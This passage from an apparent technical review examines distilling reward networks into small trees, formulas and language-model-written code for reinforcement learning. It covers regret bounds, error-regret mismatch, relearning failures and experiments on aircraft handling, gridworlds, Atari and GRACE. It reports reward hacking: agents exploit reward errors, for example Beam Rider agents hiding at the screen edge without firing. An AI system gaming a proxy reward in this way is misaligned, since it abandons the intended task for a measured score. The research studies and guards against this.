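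But an agent that finds the overvalued state and stays there collects 1 too much reward at every step, or 100 in total. If the state's gold reward is 0 and the best alternative gives 0.9 per step, the agent still prefers the overvalued state because the surrogate assigns it 1. Ignoring the time it takes to get there, the agent loses 90 in gold return.

The average misleads because it weights each state by how often it occurs in the data, whereas a return weights it by how often the agent visits. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, correct for this with a ratio $K$. At every step of an episode, neither $\pi^*$ nor $\hat\pi$ may be more than $K$ times as likely to make a particular transition as the data are to contain it. The bound then becomes

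$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2K\bar e}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the example, $K$ is 10,000, because the agent spends all its time in a state that makes up one ten-thousandth of the data. The bound is therefore 200, which is correct but useless. If the agent visits a state that is missing from the data, no finite $K$ exists, so there is no guarantee. The engineer also has to choose the data before $\hat\pi$ exists, when $K$ is still unknown. Gleave and colleagues advise using data that cover every plausible transition but leave out impossible ones, which would take weight in the average away from transitions that can happen.

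They also built a reward function to show the danger. In PointMaze, a simulated task, an agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. The reward function, named Mirage, equals the gold reward except near one state on the far side of the maze, where it pays more than the goal does. Random behaviour rarely reaches that state, and expert behaviour almost never does. Gleave and colleagues compared Mirage with a reward learned from preferences, using a measure of distance that runs from 0 to 1:

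| Reward | Distance from gold, random data | Distance from gold, expert data | Distance from gold, mixed data | Gold return of agents trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Agents trained on the gold reward scored −5.19. Mirage looked like the better of the two rewards on random data and on expert data, and on expert data the measurement found no difference between it and the gold reward. Its error showed up only on the mixture of random and expert behaviour, because the expert's actions often took the agent around the wall and the random ones took it away from the goal.

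The distance in the table is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It ignores differences that cannot change which policy is best, such as a change of scale, and then measures how well the two rewards correlate on the chosen data. This suits a surrogate, whose scale is largely arbitrary. Gleave and colleagues also prove a regret bound for EPIC, but it contains the same factor $K$. *STARC* (2023) also objects that the bound is not relative to the gap in return between the best and worst policies. The bound depends on the size of the reward function, which can be huge even when that gap is close to zero.

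A large distance doesn't prove that a surrogate is bad, either. Gleave and colleagues point out that if the next state is random regardless of what the agent does, all policies get the same return, so even a completely wrong reward causes no regret.

### Error-regret mismatch

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang et al. (2025) use the term error-regret mismatch for a learned reward that has a low error on its data but produces a policy with large regret. They call a data distribution "safe" for a given error and regret if every reward function within that error leads to a policy below that regret. In their theorems, the error is averaged and divided by the gold reward's range, and regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

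The positive theorem assumes that the data give every combination of state and action some probability. Any limit on regret is then achievable if the average error is small enough. How small depends on the rarest combination. With $D_{\min}$ for its probability and $L$ for the limit on regret, an average error below

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{\text{range of returns}}{\text{range of rewards}}\cdot D_{\min}\cdot L$$

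is enough, and Fluri and colleagues show that no condition of this kind could be looser by more than a factor of $\sqrt 2$. Take 10,000 equally common combinations, rewards from 0 to 1, returns from 0 to 100 and a limit of 0.1. The average error then has to stay below about 0.000007. The surrogate with one bad state in 10,000 misses that by a factor of 14, although it is right 99.99 percent of the time. Real data are never uniform, so the rarest combination is usually much rarer than this and the requirement much stricter.

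The negative results start from a fixed permitted error. The data are unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least $L$ and all the states and actions it ever visits have a combined probability in the data below that error. The proof constructs a reward function that gives the maximum reward along that policy's path and equals the gold reward everywhere else. Its average error stays within the limit, but the bad policy becomes optimal. Low combined probability is a sufficient condition for this failure but not a necessary one, because an agent can also pass through states that are common in the data to reach a rare one, as the lander does when it descends normally and then hovers.

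No data are safe for a task with many bad policies whose visits never overlap, because the data cannot cover all of them well. For an error of 0.01, "many" means at least 100. Such policies must all take different first actions, so the result matters mainly for tasks with many possible actions. Lunar Lander has four actions and therefore allows at most four such policies.

All of this is worst-case analysis. In a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Lukas Fluri stresses that the definition of safety doesn't depend on how likely training is to produce the bad reward function, and expects deep learning to do better than the worst case. Fluri and colleagues also derive a set of linear inequalities that test exactly whether data is safe, but computing them requires the gold reward and the dynamics of the environment.

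The theorems apply to distillation if the network replaces the gold reward and the labelled states replace the data. A surrogate that matches the network closely on average can still lead to a policy that the network would score badly. The engineer can easily get more labels and measure the error, but more labels don't push the error of a 20-leaf tree below what 20 leaves can achieve. The proofs allow any reward function, including ones with a narrow peak where it does the most damage. A small tree can't represent most of those, so the worst case for small trees may be milder. But a single wrong leaf is still enough to cause a large loss of performance if it covers states that are rare in the data and easy for the agent to reach.

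### What regularization can guarantee

A common precaution, called policy regularization, is to penalize the new policy for departing from a reference policy that already behaves acceptably. In training language models from human feedback, the penalty is usually the KL divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ.

Fluri and colleagues prove that regularization helps under conditions much like the earlier ones. If the data cover everything, the reference policy incurs the lowest penalty, and the gold reward would justify moving away from it, then a small enough error in the learned reward guarantees that the trained policy has less regret than the reference policy. But for any fixed penalty strength, the guarantee fails if the data contain too little of what some worst possible policy does. The learned reward for that behavior can then be high enough to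 outweigh the penalty. The same problem arises with the KL penalty and rewards learned from preferences if every prompt has some bad answer that is rare enough under the reference policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues reach a more hopeful result by penalizing something else. They compare where the two policies spend their time. A policy's occupancy measure gives the discounted share of its time that it spends on each state and action, and the $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence between two occupancy measures is

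$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1.$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence grows in direct proportion to the kind of ratio that $K$ measures. If an agent spends all its time on something the reference policy does one ten-thousandth of the time, the $\chi^2$ divergence between their occupancy measures is 9,999, while the KL divergence is only 9.2. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the proxy return minus a suitable $\chi^2$ penalty gives a lower bound on how much the policy improves on the reference policy's gold return. The penalty has to be stronger when the proxy and gold rewards are less correlated. In their experiments, penalties on occupancy led to higher gold returns than penalties on actions in every environment.

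The two papers do not contradict each other, because Fluri and colleagues fix the strength of the penalty and allow any data, while Laidlaw and colleagues measure the correlation on the reference policy's own behaviour and set the penalty according to it. An engineer who has a decent reference policy could add such a penalty when training on a surrogate. The agent would no longer train on the surrogate alone, and the more it needed the penalty, the less of its good behaviour would be due to the tree or formula.

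### Two sources of error

The bounds concern the difference between surrogate and gold reward, but a distilled surrogate is two steps away from the gold reward. In any state,

$$\text{surrogate} - \text{gold} = (\text{surrogate} - \text{network}) + (\text{network} - \text{gold}).$$

Overestimates of reward add up across steps, so each step increases the bound on regret. Fidelity measures only the difference between the surrogate and the network, which an engineer can calculate in any state without human feedback. The difference between the network and the gold reward is unknown outside benchmarks.

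On the track, the network wrongly pays 1.5 between 2.2 and 2.3, and the two-leaf tree wrongly pays 1 between 7.5 and 8:

| Position | Gold | Network | Tree | Tree − network | Network − gold | Tree − gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| 7.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent trained on the network maximizes the network's reward by stopping at 2.25, but it earns no gold reward there. The tree differs from the network at that point by exactly the network's error, so an agent trained on the tree has no reason to stop there. It continues and, because of an error that the tree added, can settle at 7.7, where it also earns no gold reward. If the tree's threshold had been at 8, replacing the network with the tree would have turned an agent that earns no gold reward into a perfect one.

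If the surrogate equals the network in every state the agent can reach, every policy has the same return on both, so the same policies are best. The surrogate then has every flaw of the network, so replacing the network can reduce regret only where the surrogate differs from it, and only if the difference offsets the network's error. A small exception is that some changes to a reward make the best policy easier to find without changing it, so an unfaithful surrogate could also help by speeding up training.

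A regression tree differs systematically from the network because each leaf assigns the average of the network's labels in it. The tree therefore lowers the reward wherever the network is above the leaf's average and raises it wherever the network is below. Lowering the reward removes an exploit if the network's label was high by mistake, but it removes a distinction the agent needed if the label was high for a good reason. The fitting algorithm can't distinguish these cases because it has only the labels.

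Distillation keeps the differences that reduce squared error the most, which are the large ones that affect many states. It should therefore help most when the network's errors are confined to a few states and the distinctions that matter affect many. Experiments are needed to determine whether this is usually the case. A fidelity score isn't enough, because helpful and harmful departures from the network lower it equally.

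### Reward networks that fail on a fresh agent

The reward network's own error often stays hidden until someone trains a new agent on the network. McKinney and colleagues call it a relearning failure when a frozen reward that worked well for the original agent leads a randomly initialized one to a low gold return. In their HalfCheetah experiment, a simulated judge with access to the gold reward answered 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips. For each amount of training, they learned ten rewards, froze them and trained five fresh agents on each, 50 in total, using the same algorithm and settings as before. Longer training helped the original agent but harmed the fresh ones.

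Their two-room world, a grid of 20 by 20 cells with a gap two cells wide between the rooms, shows a cause more clearly. The original agents mostly stayed in the inner room, so the comparisons barely constrained the reward in the outer one. The networks sometimes assigned high rewards there with no basis in the data, which McKinney and colleagues call reward delusions. When a delusion was higher than any reward in the inner room, the best policy for the learned reward was to go to it. McKinney and colleagues calculated the new policies directly instead of training them, so bad luck in training can't explain the failures. Averaging five networks helped because it lowered the delusions.

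The effect does not always occur. In a smaller grid where the agent had to reach a corner, longer training didn't harm the fresh agents, even though the learned reward's EPIC distance from the gold reward eventually grew. McKinney and colleagues also caution that their gold rewards were simple. In HalfCheetah, the gold reward is essentially a linear function of the network's inputs. Ensembles may not be the right remedy in larger tasks.

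Gleave and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in PointMaze and reported exact returns. Two of their rewards came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward from expert demonstrations by training it to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's.

| Reward | Gold return of the agent trained alongside it | Gold return of fresh agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | – | −5.19 |
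| Learned from reward labels | – | −5.47 |
| Learned from preferences | – | −5.57 |
| Adversarial, from states only | −5.43 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial, from states and actions | −5.05 | −30.7 |

The adversarial rewards looked fine only when judged by the performance of the agents that had trained with them. A learned reward can also work for fresh agents, since the one learned from preferences trained them almost as well as the gold reward did.

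Later work confirms the problem for rewards learned from demonstrations. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) trained new agents on such rewards in the same environments the demonstrations came from. In Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the new agents ended with a negative return, and in three other locomotion tasks they plateaued well below the expert's level. *EvIL* attributes this to a shortcut in modern methods. Older methods trained a policy to completion after every change to the reward. Modern ones train the policy only a little between changes, and the reward may lose the guidance it once gave weaker policies.

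Sapora and colleagues kept the behaviour of all past policies in the training data, averaged five rewards and occasionally restarted the policy from random weights. With these changes, fresh agents did much better, though they needed a lot of training in some tasks.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from a hand-written reward and learns a correction to it. The method collects preferences between the behaviour of a reference policy and the behaviour of the policy currently best under the corrected reward, so the comparisons cover whatever errors in the reward that policy is exploiting. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, it matched or outperformed methods that learn a reward from scratch and needed substantially fewer preferences to produce good policies.

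The same test is harder for a frozen surrogate to pass, because no new comparisons can correct it while the agent trains. Relabelling the agent's states with the network and refitting the surrogate removes only the difference between the two, so the network's own errors remain.

Even a surrogate whose best policy is the right one may fail to train a new agent. The regret bounds assume that training gets close to the surrogate's best policy, and in the two-room world that policy was bad. In HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues suspect instead that the reward guided untrained agents poorly, which no bound on the best policy's regret rules out. A tree could have the same problem if an untrained agent starts in the middle of a large leaf, where every action it tries earns the same reward.

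## Returns of agents trained on trees, formulas and programs

Agents trained on small, readable rewards usually earn less gold return than agents trained on reward networks. The difference is a few percent on some tasks and more than half on one Atari game. None of these results comes from a distilled reward, and searches have found no experiment that distils an existing reward network into a tree, formula or program and then trains a new agent on it. Kalra and Brown leave this experiment to future work and suggest starting with networks already known to cause unintended behaviour.

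The closest experiments obtain the readable reward without distilling it from a network. Some use the directly learned trees and evolved formulas described earlier. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the reward as code from recordings of expert behaviour.

| Study | Reward | Origin | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bewley and colleagues | Tree of yes-or-no tests | Directly learned | Aircraft handling |
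| Kalra and Brown | Soft tree | Directly learned | Gridworlds, Atari games |
| Sapora and colleagues | Python function | Written as code | Simulated robots, grid mazes, phone apps |
| Sheikh and colleagues | Formula | Evolved using the gold return | Simulated robots, simple games |

Distilled policies are much better studied than distilled rewards. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, five of seven unpruned policy trees scored within 10 percent of the networks they imitated. But a policy tree chooses the actions itself, so no agent learns to exploit its errors, as an agent trained on a reward tree might.

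### Aircraft handling

The most thorough comparison of trees and networks is the aircraft study by Bewley and colleagues. Their agent flies a simulated jet relative to a second aircraft. In the Follow task, it must turn and fly in formation. In Chase, it must keep a randomly turning jet in sight without dropping below a safe altitude, and in Land, it must approach a runway. An episode lasts at most 25 steps of about a second each. For each task, Bewley and colleagues wrote a gold reward and used it to answer 1,000 comparisons among 200 flights. They gave the trees and networks the same 30 features and repeated every run ten times.

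Their main measure is the oracle regret ratio, "oracle" being their word for the gold reward:

$$\text{ORR} = \frac{J_{\text{gold}}(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J_{\text{gold}}(\pi_{\text{model}})}{J_{\text{gold}}(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J_{\text{gold}}(\pi_{\text{random}})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{gold}}$ is an agent that uses the gold reward, $\pi_{\text{model}}$ is one that uses the learned reward, and $\pi_{\text{random}}$ is one that acts at random. If the three agents earn gold returns of −100, −160 and −600, the ratio is 60/500, or 0.12. A negative ratio means that the agent with the learned reward earned a higher gold return than the agent with the gold reward.

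The table covers both of their rules for choosing a tree's splits.

| Task | Network | Tree, fewest wrong predictions | Tree, CART rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow, median of ten runs | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Follow, best run | −0.010 | 0.057 | 0.158 |
| Chase, median | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Chase, best run | −0.051 | −0.011 | 0.065 |
| Land, median | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |
| Land, best run | −0.030 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

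Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, a later version of the study, print the same figures and call the cost of switching to a tree small but variable. (The earlier version describes the returns behind the ratio as medians and the later one as averages.)

The right-hand column gives results for CART's rule, which an engineer would normally use to distil a network. Its median loss was larger than the other rule's in every task, and more than twice as large on Follow. CART's rule might do better with a network's labels than with the rough per-step credit used here.

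The gap between the median network and the better median tree shrinks from 0.12 on Follow to 0.07 on Chase and 0.036 on Land. The gold rewards become more complicated in the same order. Follow's is a weighted sum of distance, closing speed and an angle, which a tree can only approximate with steps. Chase's includes a penalty of 100 for flying below an altitude of 50, which a tree can represent with a single test. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees lose less when the gold reward is less linear, but say that this needs more experiments. The three tasks also differ in other ways, so these results can't confirm the explanation.

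The trees looked better in plots of 500 flights per model than in the ratios. On Follow, flights by the agent trained on the best tree were almost indistinguishable from flights by the agent trained on the best network. On Chase, the best tree's agent went below the safe altitude in only 8 of 500 flights. Agents trained on trees grown with CART's rule had more visible failures, including Follow flights that never reached the target position.

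The trees' more accurate predictions of comparisons on Follow and Land did not help the agents trained on them. The trees predicted better because their splits and pruning minimize wrong predictions directly, while the networks minimize a logarithmic loss. Predicting a comparison also requires only ranking two total rewards correctly. Suppose one flight closes the distance to the other jet from 100 to 10, and another stays at 100. A tree whose only threshold is at 50 ranks the two correctly, but an agent at 90 gets no extra reward for moving to 60.

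Performance held up with a quarter of the comparisons and with error rates of up to about 20 percent in the judge's answers. The difference between trees and networks tended to shrink as the data got worse. This matters for real use because human judgments contain more errors than those based on a gold reward.

The agent in these experiments is a planner called PETS, so the returns provide only limited evidence about exploits. At every step, PETS tests sequences of ten actions in a learned model of the aircraft's motion, executes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again. In the later version of the study, Bewley and colleagues trained the motion model beforehand on random flights and left it unchanged, so the planner resembles a fresh agent in carrying nothing over from earlier rewards. But it tests only 200 action sequences per decision and looks only ten steps ahead, so it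 could easily miss an exploit that a policy would find over millions of steps.

Bewley and colleagues also tried an ordinary learning agent on Follow. It needed about 50,000 episodes to match the planner's performance after 200. Of the three reward models, the trees grown by CART's rule seemed to give the best results in short training runs and the worst in long ones. Longer training may have exposed flaws in the cruder trees. The researchers tested this on only one task and had no time to check the others.

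### Digit gridworlds

Kalra and Brown tested soft trees in gridworlds where each cell shows a handwritten digit, and the digit's value is the gold reward. The reward model takes only the 28-by-28-pixel image as input and learns from comparisons of paths. The smaller world has 25 cells with digits from 0 to 3, and its tree has four leaves. The larger one has 100 cells with digits from 0 to 9, and its tree has depth 4 and 16 leaves. The table gives the gold return as a percentage of the best policy's return, averaged over 100 worlds.

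| Reward | Digits 0–3 | Digits 0–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, interpolating leaves, soft output | 98.06 | 97.3 |
| Tree, interpolating leaves, hard output | 95.27 | 92.9 |
| Tree, full list of rewards, soft or hard output | 71.7 | 79.6 |
| Network | 99.5 | 97.7 |
| Random policy | 7.6 | 7.9 |

Agents trained on trees with interpolating leaves and soft output did almost as well as those trained on the network. With hard output, they lost 7.1 percent of the best return in the larger world, about three times the network's loss. Agents trained on trees with a full list of possible rewards did far worse. In the smaller world, the leaves of these trees had all settled on 0 or 3. Soft and hard output gave the same result for these trees because almost every test sent an image down one branch with near certainty.

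A gridworld of digits suits a tree unusually well. The gold reward takes four values in one world and ten in the other, and each tree has at least that many leaves. Each cell holds a whole digit, and an agent can't encounter images outside the range that the reward model learned from. The percentages therefore show how well a tree can do when its constant leaves match the task, but they are weak evidence about continuous states such as the height of a lander.

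### Breakout and Beam Rider

In the Atari experiments, Kalra and Brown learned each reward from an existing set of comparisons before training agents on it, as an engineer with a distilled surrogate would. The reward tree receives four consecutive video frames. Its tests use a small convolutional filter, a standard component of image-recognition networks, and its leaves interpolate between 0 and 1. They compared it with T-REX, an earlier method that learns a convolutional reward network from the same data. They trained ten agents per reward for 10 million steps each and scored them by the game's own points over 100 episodes.

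They also report the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the results, because one exceptional run among ten can distort an ordinary mean. The penalty in the table pushes each test to send about half of all inputs down each branch.

| Reward | Breakout, mean | Breakout, interquartile mean | Beam Rider, mean | Beam Rider, interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft output | 20.2 | 12.8 | 237.2 | 94.9 |
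| Tree, hard output | 50.0 | 16.6 | 189.4 | 64.1 |
| Tree with penalty, soft output | 83.5 | 29.3 | 39.9 | 30.2 |
| Tree with penalty, hard output | 51.5 | 15.0 | 107.6 | 7.6 |
| Network (T-REX) | 58.3 | 48.9 | 323.1 | 254.9 |

In Breakout, agents trained on the best tree had a mean score of 83.5, against 58.3 for agents trained on the network. A few very good runs account for much of the tree's average, and its standard deviation was 130.9, against 42.4 for the network. By interquartile mean, which reduces the effect of such runs, the best tree reached 60 percent of the network's score in Breakout and 37 percent in Beam Rider.

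Kalra and Brown conclude that soft output gives the best performance. The best tree in each game uses soft output, and on the interquartile mean soft output wins three of the four pairings, losing only in Breakout without the penalty. The penalty raised returns in Breakout only with soft output, and lowered them in Beam Rider. With ten agents per cell and spreads this large, the smaller differences may be noise.

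Breakout gives points for each brick the ball destroys. The tree instead rewards states in which many bricks are already missing, and Kalra and Brown found no sign that it detects when the ball hits a brick. This difference does little harm in the ordinary game because the agent can remove bricks only by hitting them.

In Beam Rider, where the player shoots at enemy ships, the misplaced reward led agents from several training runs to move to one end of the screen and learn to stay alive there without ever firing, so they scored nothing for destroyed ships. The tree's tests suggest that they didn't fire because hitting a ship lowers their reward. The tree gives a reward of 1 to states in which a hit looks imminent and 0 to states in which the screen flashes yellow, which happens both when the agent destroys a ship and when it loses a life.

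Agents trained on the T-REX network also hid at the edge and didn't shoot, so the tree's shape can't fully explain this behavior. Both models learned from the same comparisons and probably confused the two kinds of flash. Kalra and Brown could see the error in the tree before training any agent, but they found it in the network only by watching the trained agents play. The tree still had the error, and its agents scored lower than the network's.

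An agent that hides and survives may well get high reward from the learned function. That would be reward hacking, but the game scores alone aren't enough to confirm it.

### Rewards that a language model writes as code

GRACE (short for "Generating Rewards As CodE") starts from recordings of an expert and of a random policy. A language model reads some of them and writes several Python functions, each of which maps a state to a reward. An evolutionary search then improves the functions over up to 100 generations. The language model receives a function's source code together with states that it scored wrongly, and writes a revised version. The search keeps the functions with the highest fitness,

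$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D_r] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}[\log(1 - D_r)], \qquad D_r = \frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)} + \pi(a|s)},$$

where $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the agent's policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. $D_r$ works as an estimate of the probability that the behaviour came from the expert. Suppose $\pi(a|s)$ is 0.25. A reward of 2 gives $D_r = 0.97$, which costs only 0.03 in fitness if the state is the expert's but 3.4 if it isn't. A reward of −2 in a state that isn't the expert's costs 0.43.

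Sapora and colleagues then train an agent on the best function and add the states it visits to the examples that should get low reward. This resembles the relabelling loop for distilled surrogates, but no reward network supplies the labels, so the loop can't reinforce a network's mistakes. It also differs in that every state the agent visits counts as a bad example, even if the agent behaved well there. If the agent finds a way to earn reward that the expert never used, the next revision of the function scores better if it stops rewarding that behaviour.

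They ran ten rounds of this loop on four simulated robots and compared the results with those of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Like AIRL, GAIL trains a network to tell the expert from the agent. The table shows average gold returns over five runs.

| Robot | Gold reward | Code, GPT-4o | Code, Qwen3-Coder-30B | GAIL | AIRL |
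|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2212 | 2143 | 2106 | 2056 | 2028 |
| Walker | 2675 | 2072 | 2229 | 1982 | 2108 |
| Ant | 6239 | 5707 | 6085 | 5521 | 4308 |
| Humanoid | 6455 | 5809 | 5921 | 6521 | 6512 |

Agents trained on code reached between 77 and 98 percent of the return of agents trained on the gold reward. On Hopper and Ant, they did better than agents trained on either network. On Walker, the standard deviations are as large as 600, so the ranking means little. On Humanoid, agents trained on code had returns about 10 percent lower than those trained on either network, although Sapora and colleagues write in their summary of the results that GRACE matches or beats the baselines on every task.

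The GRACE paper suggests that the language models had trouble reading the long lists of numbers that describe the Humanoid's state. To help, GRACE lets the model write a function that computes statistics for each feature, such as the difference between its averages in the expert recordings and in the others. This was enough for the simpler robots. GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder-30B are both far behind current models, so the weakness may come more from those models than from using code as the reward.

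BabyAI is a set of small grid mazes with written instructions such as "go to the red ball". The comparison on BabyAI covers only GAIL. GRACE did not use its loop, because eight expert recordings per task were enough to separate expert states from the rest. GAIL had 2,000 recordings per task. Agents trained on GRACE's code succeeded at least as often as GAIL's on all 20 levels and more often on 16. On the OpenTwoDoors level, the success rate was 100 percent with GRACE and 37 percent with GAIL.

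Part of this advantage may come from a difference in input. The code reads an array that lists the type and colour of the object in each cell, while GAIL's reward model, a vision-language network with half a billion parameters, takes images. A network given the same array might have done much better.

The code also contained errors. For OpenTwoDoors, GRACE often proposed a reward that ignored the order in which the agent should open the doors. In SortColors, where the agent has to carry two balls to the correct rooms, some rewards gave credit for picking up both balls and dropping them anywhere. The success rates don't show how much harm the second error would do, because agents trained on the gold reward never solved that level either. According to Sapora and colleagues, one suitable counterexample would fix such errors, and so would treating all the agent's own states as bad examples.

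### Formulas chosen for their results

Sheikh and colleagues selected their formulas by gold return, which removed any formula that an agent exploited at the expense of that return. Their returns show whether a small formula can contain enough information to train an agent, but not how often agents would exploit a formula fitted without the gold reward.

In the simple games PixelCopter and Catcher, agents trained only on these formulas reached the maximum score. On four simulated robots they did poorly, even with 150 million frames of training. They slightly outperformed a neural method called Curiosity on three of the four, but this is weak evidence in the formulas' favor because Curiosity failed to learn an effective policy on any of the robots.

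The paper's better-known results come from a combined system. Half of its agents train on formulas, and the other half evolve through random changes to their policies and selection by gold return. The two halves share their experience, and the system's score is that of the best policy from either half. The system beat evolution alone on three of the four robots, which suggests that the formulas helped. But because the best policy can come from the evolved half, the system's score doesn't measure how well an agent trained on a formula performs.

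### Why constant leaves are hard to learn from

Inside a leaf, an untrained agent can't tell good actions from bad ones until it happens to cross a threshold. On the one-dimensional track, the two-leaf tree has its threshold at x = 7.5. An untrained agent that starts at 0 and moves one unit left or right at random reaches the upper leaf in only about 8 percent of 20-step episodes, and in the rest its return is 0 whatever it does.

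The table shows how much the reward rises when the agent takes one step to the right under that tree, a soft version of it with $\beta = 2$, and the fitted line 0.109x − 0.273.

| Step | Tree, hard output | Tree, soft output | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.109 |
| From 4 to 5 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.109 |
| From 6 to 7 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.109 |
| From 7 to 8 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.109 |

Soft output helps only near the threshold. At the start of the track, it rises so little that random variation in training would hide the increase. The line rewards every step to the right equally.

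Kalra and Brown suspect that hard output did worse in the more complex tasks because it makes the reward too sparse. Their results mostly fit this explanation. With interpolating leaves, hard output scored lower in both gridworlds and in three of the four Atari pairings. They describe a conflict between rewards that guide learning well and rewards that people can read.

Once the agent on the track has reached the upper leaf a few times, the flat reward no longer stops it from learning. Its learning algorithm gives some credit to the steps that led to the leaf, and discounting makes an early arrival worth more than a late one. Training time also doesn't change which policy is best for the tree, so an agent with a low return on both the tree and the gold reward may only need longer training.

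### How a surrogate can beat the gold reward

The gold reward can be flat too. In BabyAI, agents receive it only when they succeed. Agents trained on GRACE's code did better than agents trained on the gold reward on seven of the 20 levels and worse on four. On a level that involves opening a particular door, the code led to a success rate of 100 percent after 10 million steps, compared with 39 percent for the gold reward. On another that involves going to a door, the rates were 99 and 74 percent. The code's largest deficit was on a level where the agent has to find a key and then open the door of the same colour, with success rates of 35 percent for the code and 79 percent for the gold reward.

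The code has an advantage because it can reward partial progress (shaping). One function for reaching a named object gives 100 when the object is directly in front of the agent and otherwise $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the distance to the object in cells. Moving from four cells away to three raises the reward from 0.20 to 0.25, so the agent can learn from steps taken well before it reaches the goal. If a function separates the recordings well but trains poor agents, GRACE prompts the language model to revise it so that the reward rises steadily along the expert's path. In OpenTwoDoors, agents got stuck when trained on the original function but solved the level after such revisions.

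Some shaping can't change which policy is best. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any bounded score for states, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$. Over an episode without end, the discounted additions are

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0),$$

because each term $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$ cancels against the next one. Every policy's return from a given starting state changes by the same amount, so their order stays the same. With $\Phi = 0.1x$ on the track and $\gamma = 0.99$, moving from 3 to 4 earns an extra 0.096 and moving from 3 to 2 costs 0.102. An agent that goes back and forth gains nothing in the long run.

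Nothing forces a surrogate fitted to a network's outputs to take this form. GRACE's function doesn't, because it rewards the agent for being near the object at every step, not just for getting nearer. An agent that stood beside the object without facing it would receive 0.5 per step, or 50 over an episode of 100 steps. Success ends the episode with a reward of 100, so the agent gets more by succeeding, but it would get more by standing there if the success reward were 10.

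The negative regret ratios in the aircraft tasks are less clear evidence of shaping. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards may have guided the agent better than the gold reward did. Some of the extra features in the best tree for Chase may have helped. But that tree was the best of ten and its ratio was only −0.011, so its result could also be luck. The network's median of −0.030 on the same task is harder to attribute to luck. The standard of comparison is also a planner that looks ten steps ahead in episodes of 20, not the best possible policy. A reward that makes up for this short view can beat the gold reward without being more accurate.

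Two rewards based on the same information can train agents differently. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) divides methods such as GAIL into two steps. They first estimate how much more often the expert behaves in a certain way than the agent does, then convert that ratio into a reward. The paper argues that researchers have largely overlooked how much the conversion affects training and final performance. It uses a language model to search for better conversions and evaluates each by the policy it produces. Distillation also changes the form of a reward, but squared error measures only how far the surrogate's values are from the network's, so two trees with the same error can differ greatly in how early they guide an untrained agent.

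## Whether a simpler reward is harder to exploit

A small surrogate might be worth using despite lower returns if agents found fewer ways to exploit it. A surrogate can improve on its reward network only where the two differ, so a small tree has to leave out the network's mistakes and keep what matters. Small trees could do this in three ways. Each leaf averages the network's labels, which flattens narrow peaks. The leaf values limit how much reward any state can give. A tree with few tests also uses few features, so the agent has fewer quantities to manipulate. Evidence for one of these mechanisms is only weak evidence for the others.

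### Averaging away narrow peaks

On the one-dimensional track, an agent trained on the reward network stops in the false spike near x = 2.25. The two-leaf tree does not contain the spike because none of the whole-number samples fell in it, so an agent trained on the tree moves past that point.

Missing the spike was partly luck. Suppose the engineer adds one sample at x = 2.25, which the network labels 1.5. The effect depends on the size of the tree:

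| Leaves | Reward at 2.25 | Range with that reward | Reward above 7.5 | Best place for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.167 | below 7.5 | 1 | above 7.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | below 2.625 | 1 | above 7.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.125 to 2.625 | 1 | 2.125 to 2.625 |

With two leaves, nine samples share the false reward, which comes to 1.5/9, or 0.167. The agent collects this small amount anywhere below 7.5, so it still gains by moving up. With three leaves, it has to give up 0.375 per step and cross a stretch with no reward. An agent that values later rewards gains by crossing, but an untrained agent may never discover that.

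The four-leaf tree's copy of the spike is five times as wide as the original, so it is also easier to find. An agent that moves in steps of 0.5 from a random starting point lands in the original spike on about one pass in five, but it lands in the copy on every pass.

A straight line fitted to the same twelve labels becomes 0.076x + 0.012. It is flatter than before and does not reproduce the spike, but it still rises towards the goal.

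Averaging works only when the spike is modest. If the network assigned a reward of 5 in the spike instead of 1.5, that one label would dominate the squared error, and the two-leaf tree would use its only split at 2.625. The lower leaf would then give a reward of 5/4 = 1.25 and the upper leaf 3/8 = 0.375, so the agent would do best to stay at the start. A mistake 0.1 wide would spread to everything below 2.625, and the tree would no longer distinguish the goal from the stretch before it.

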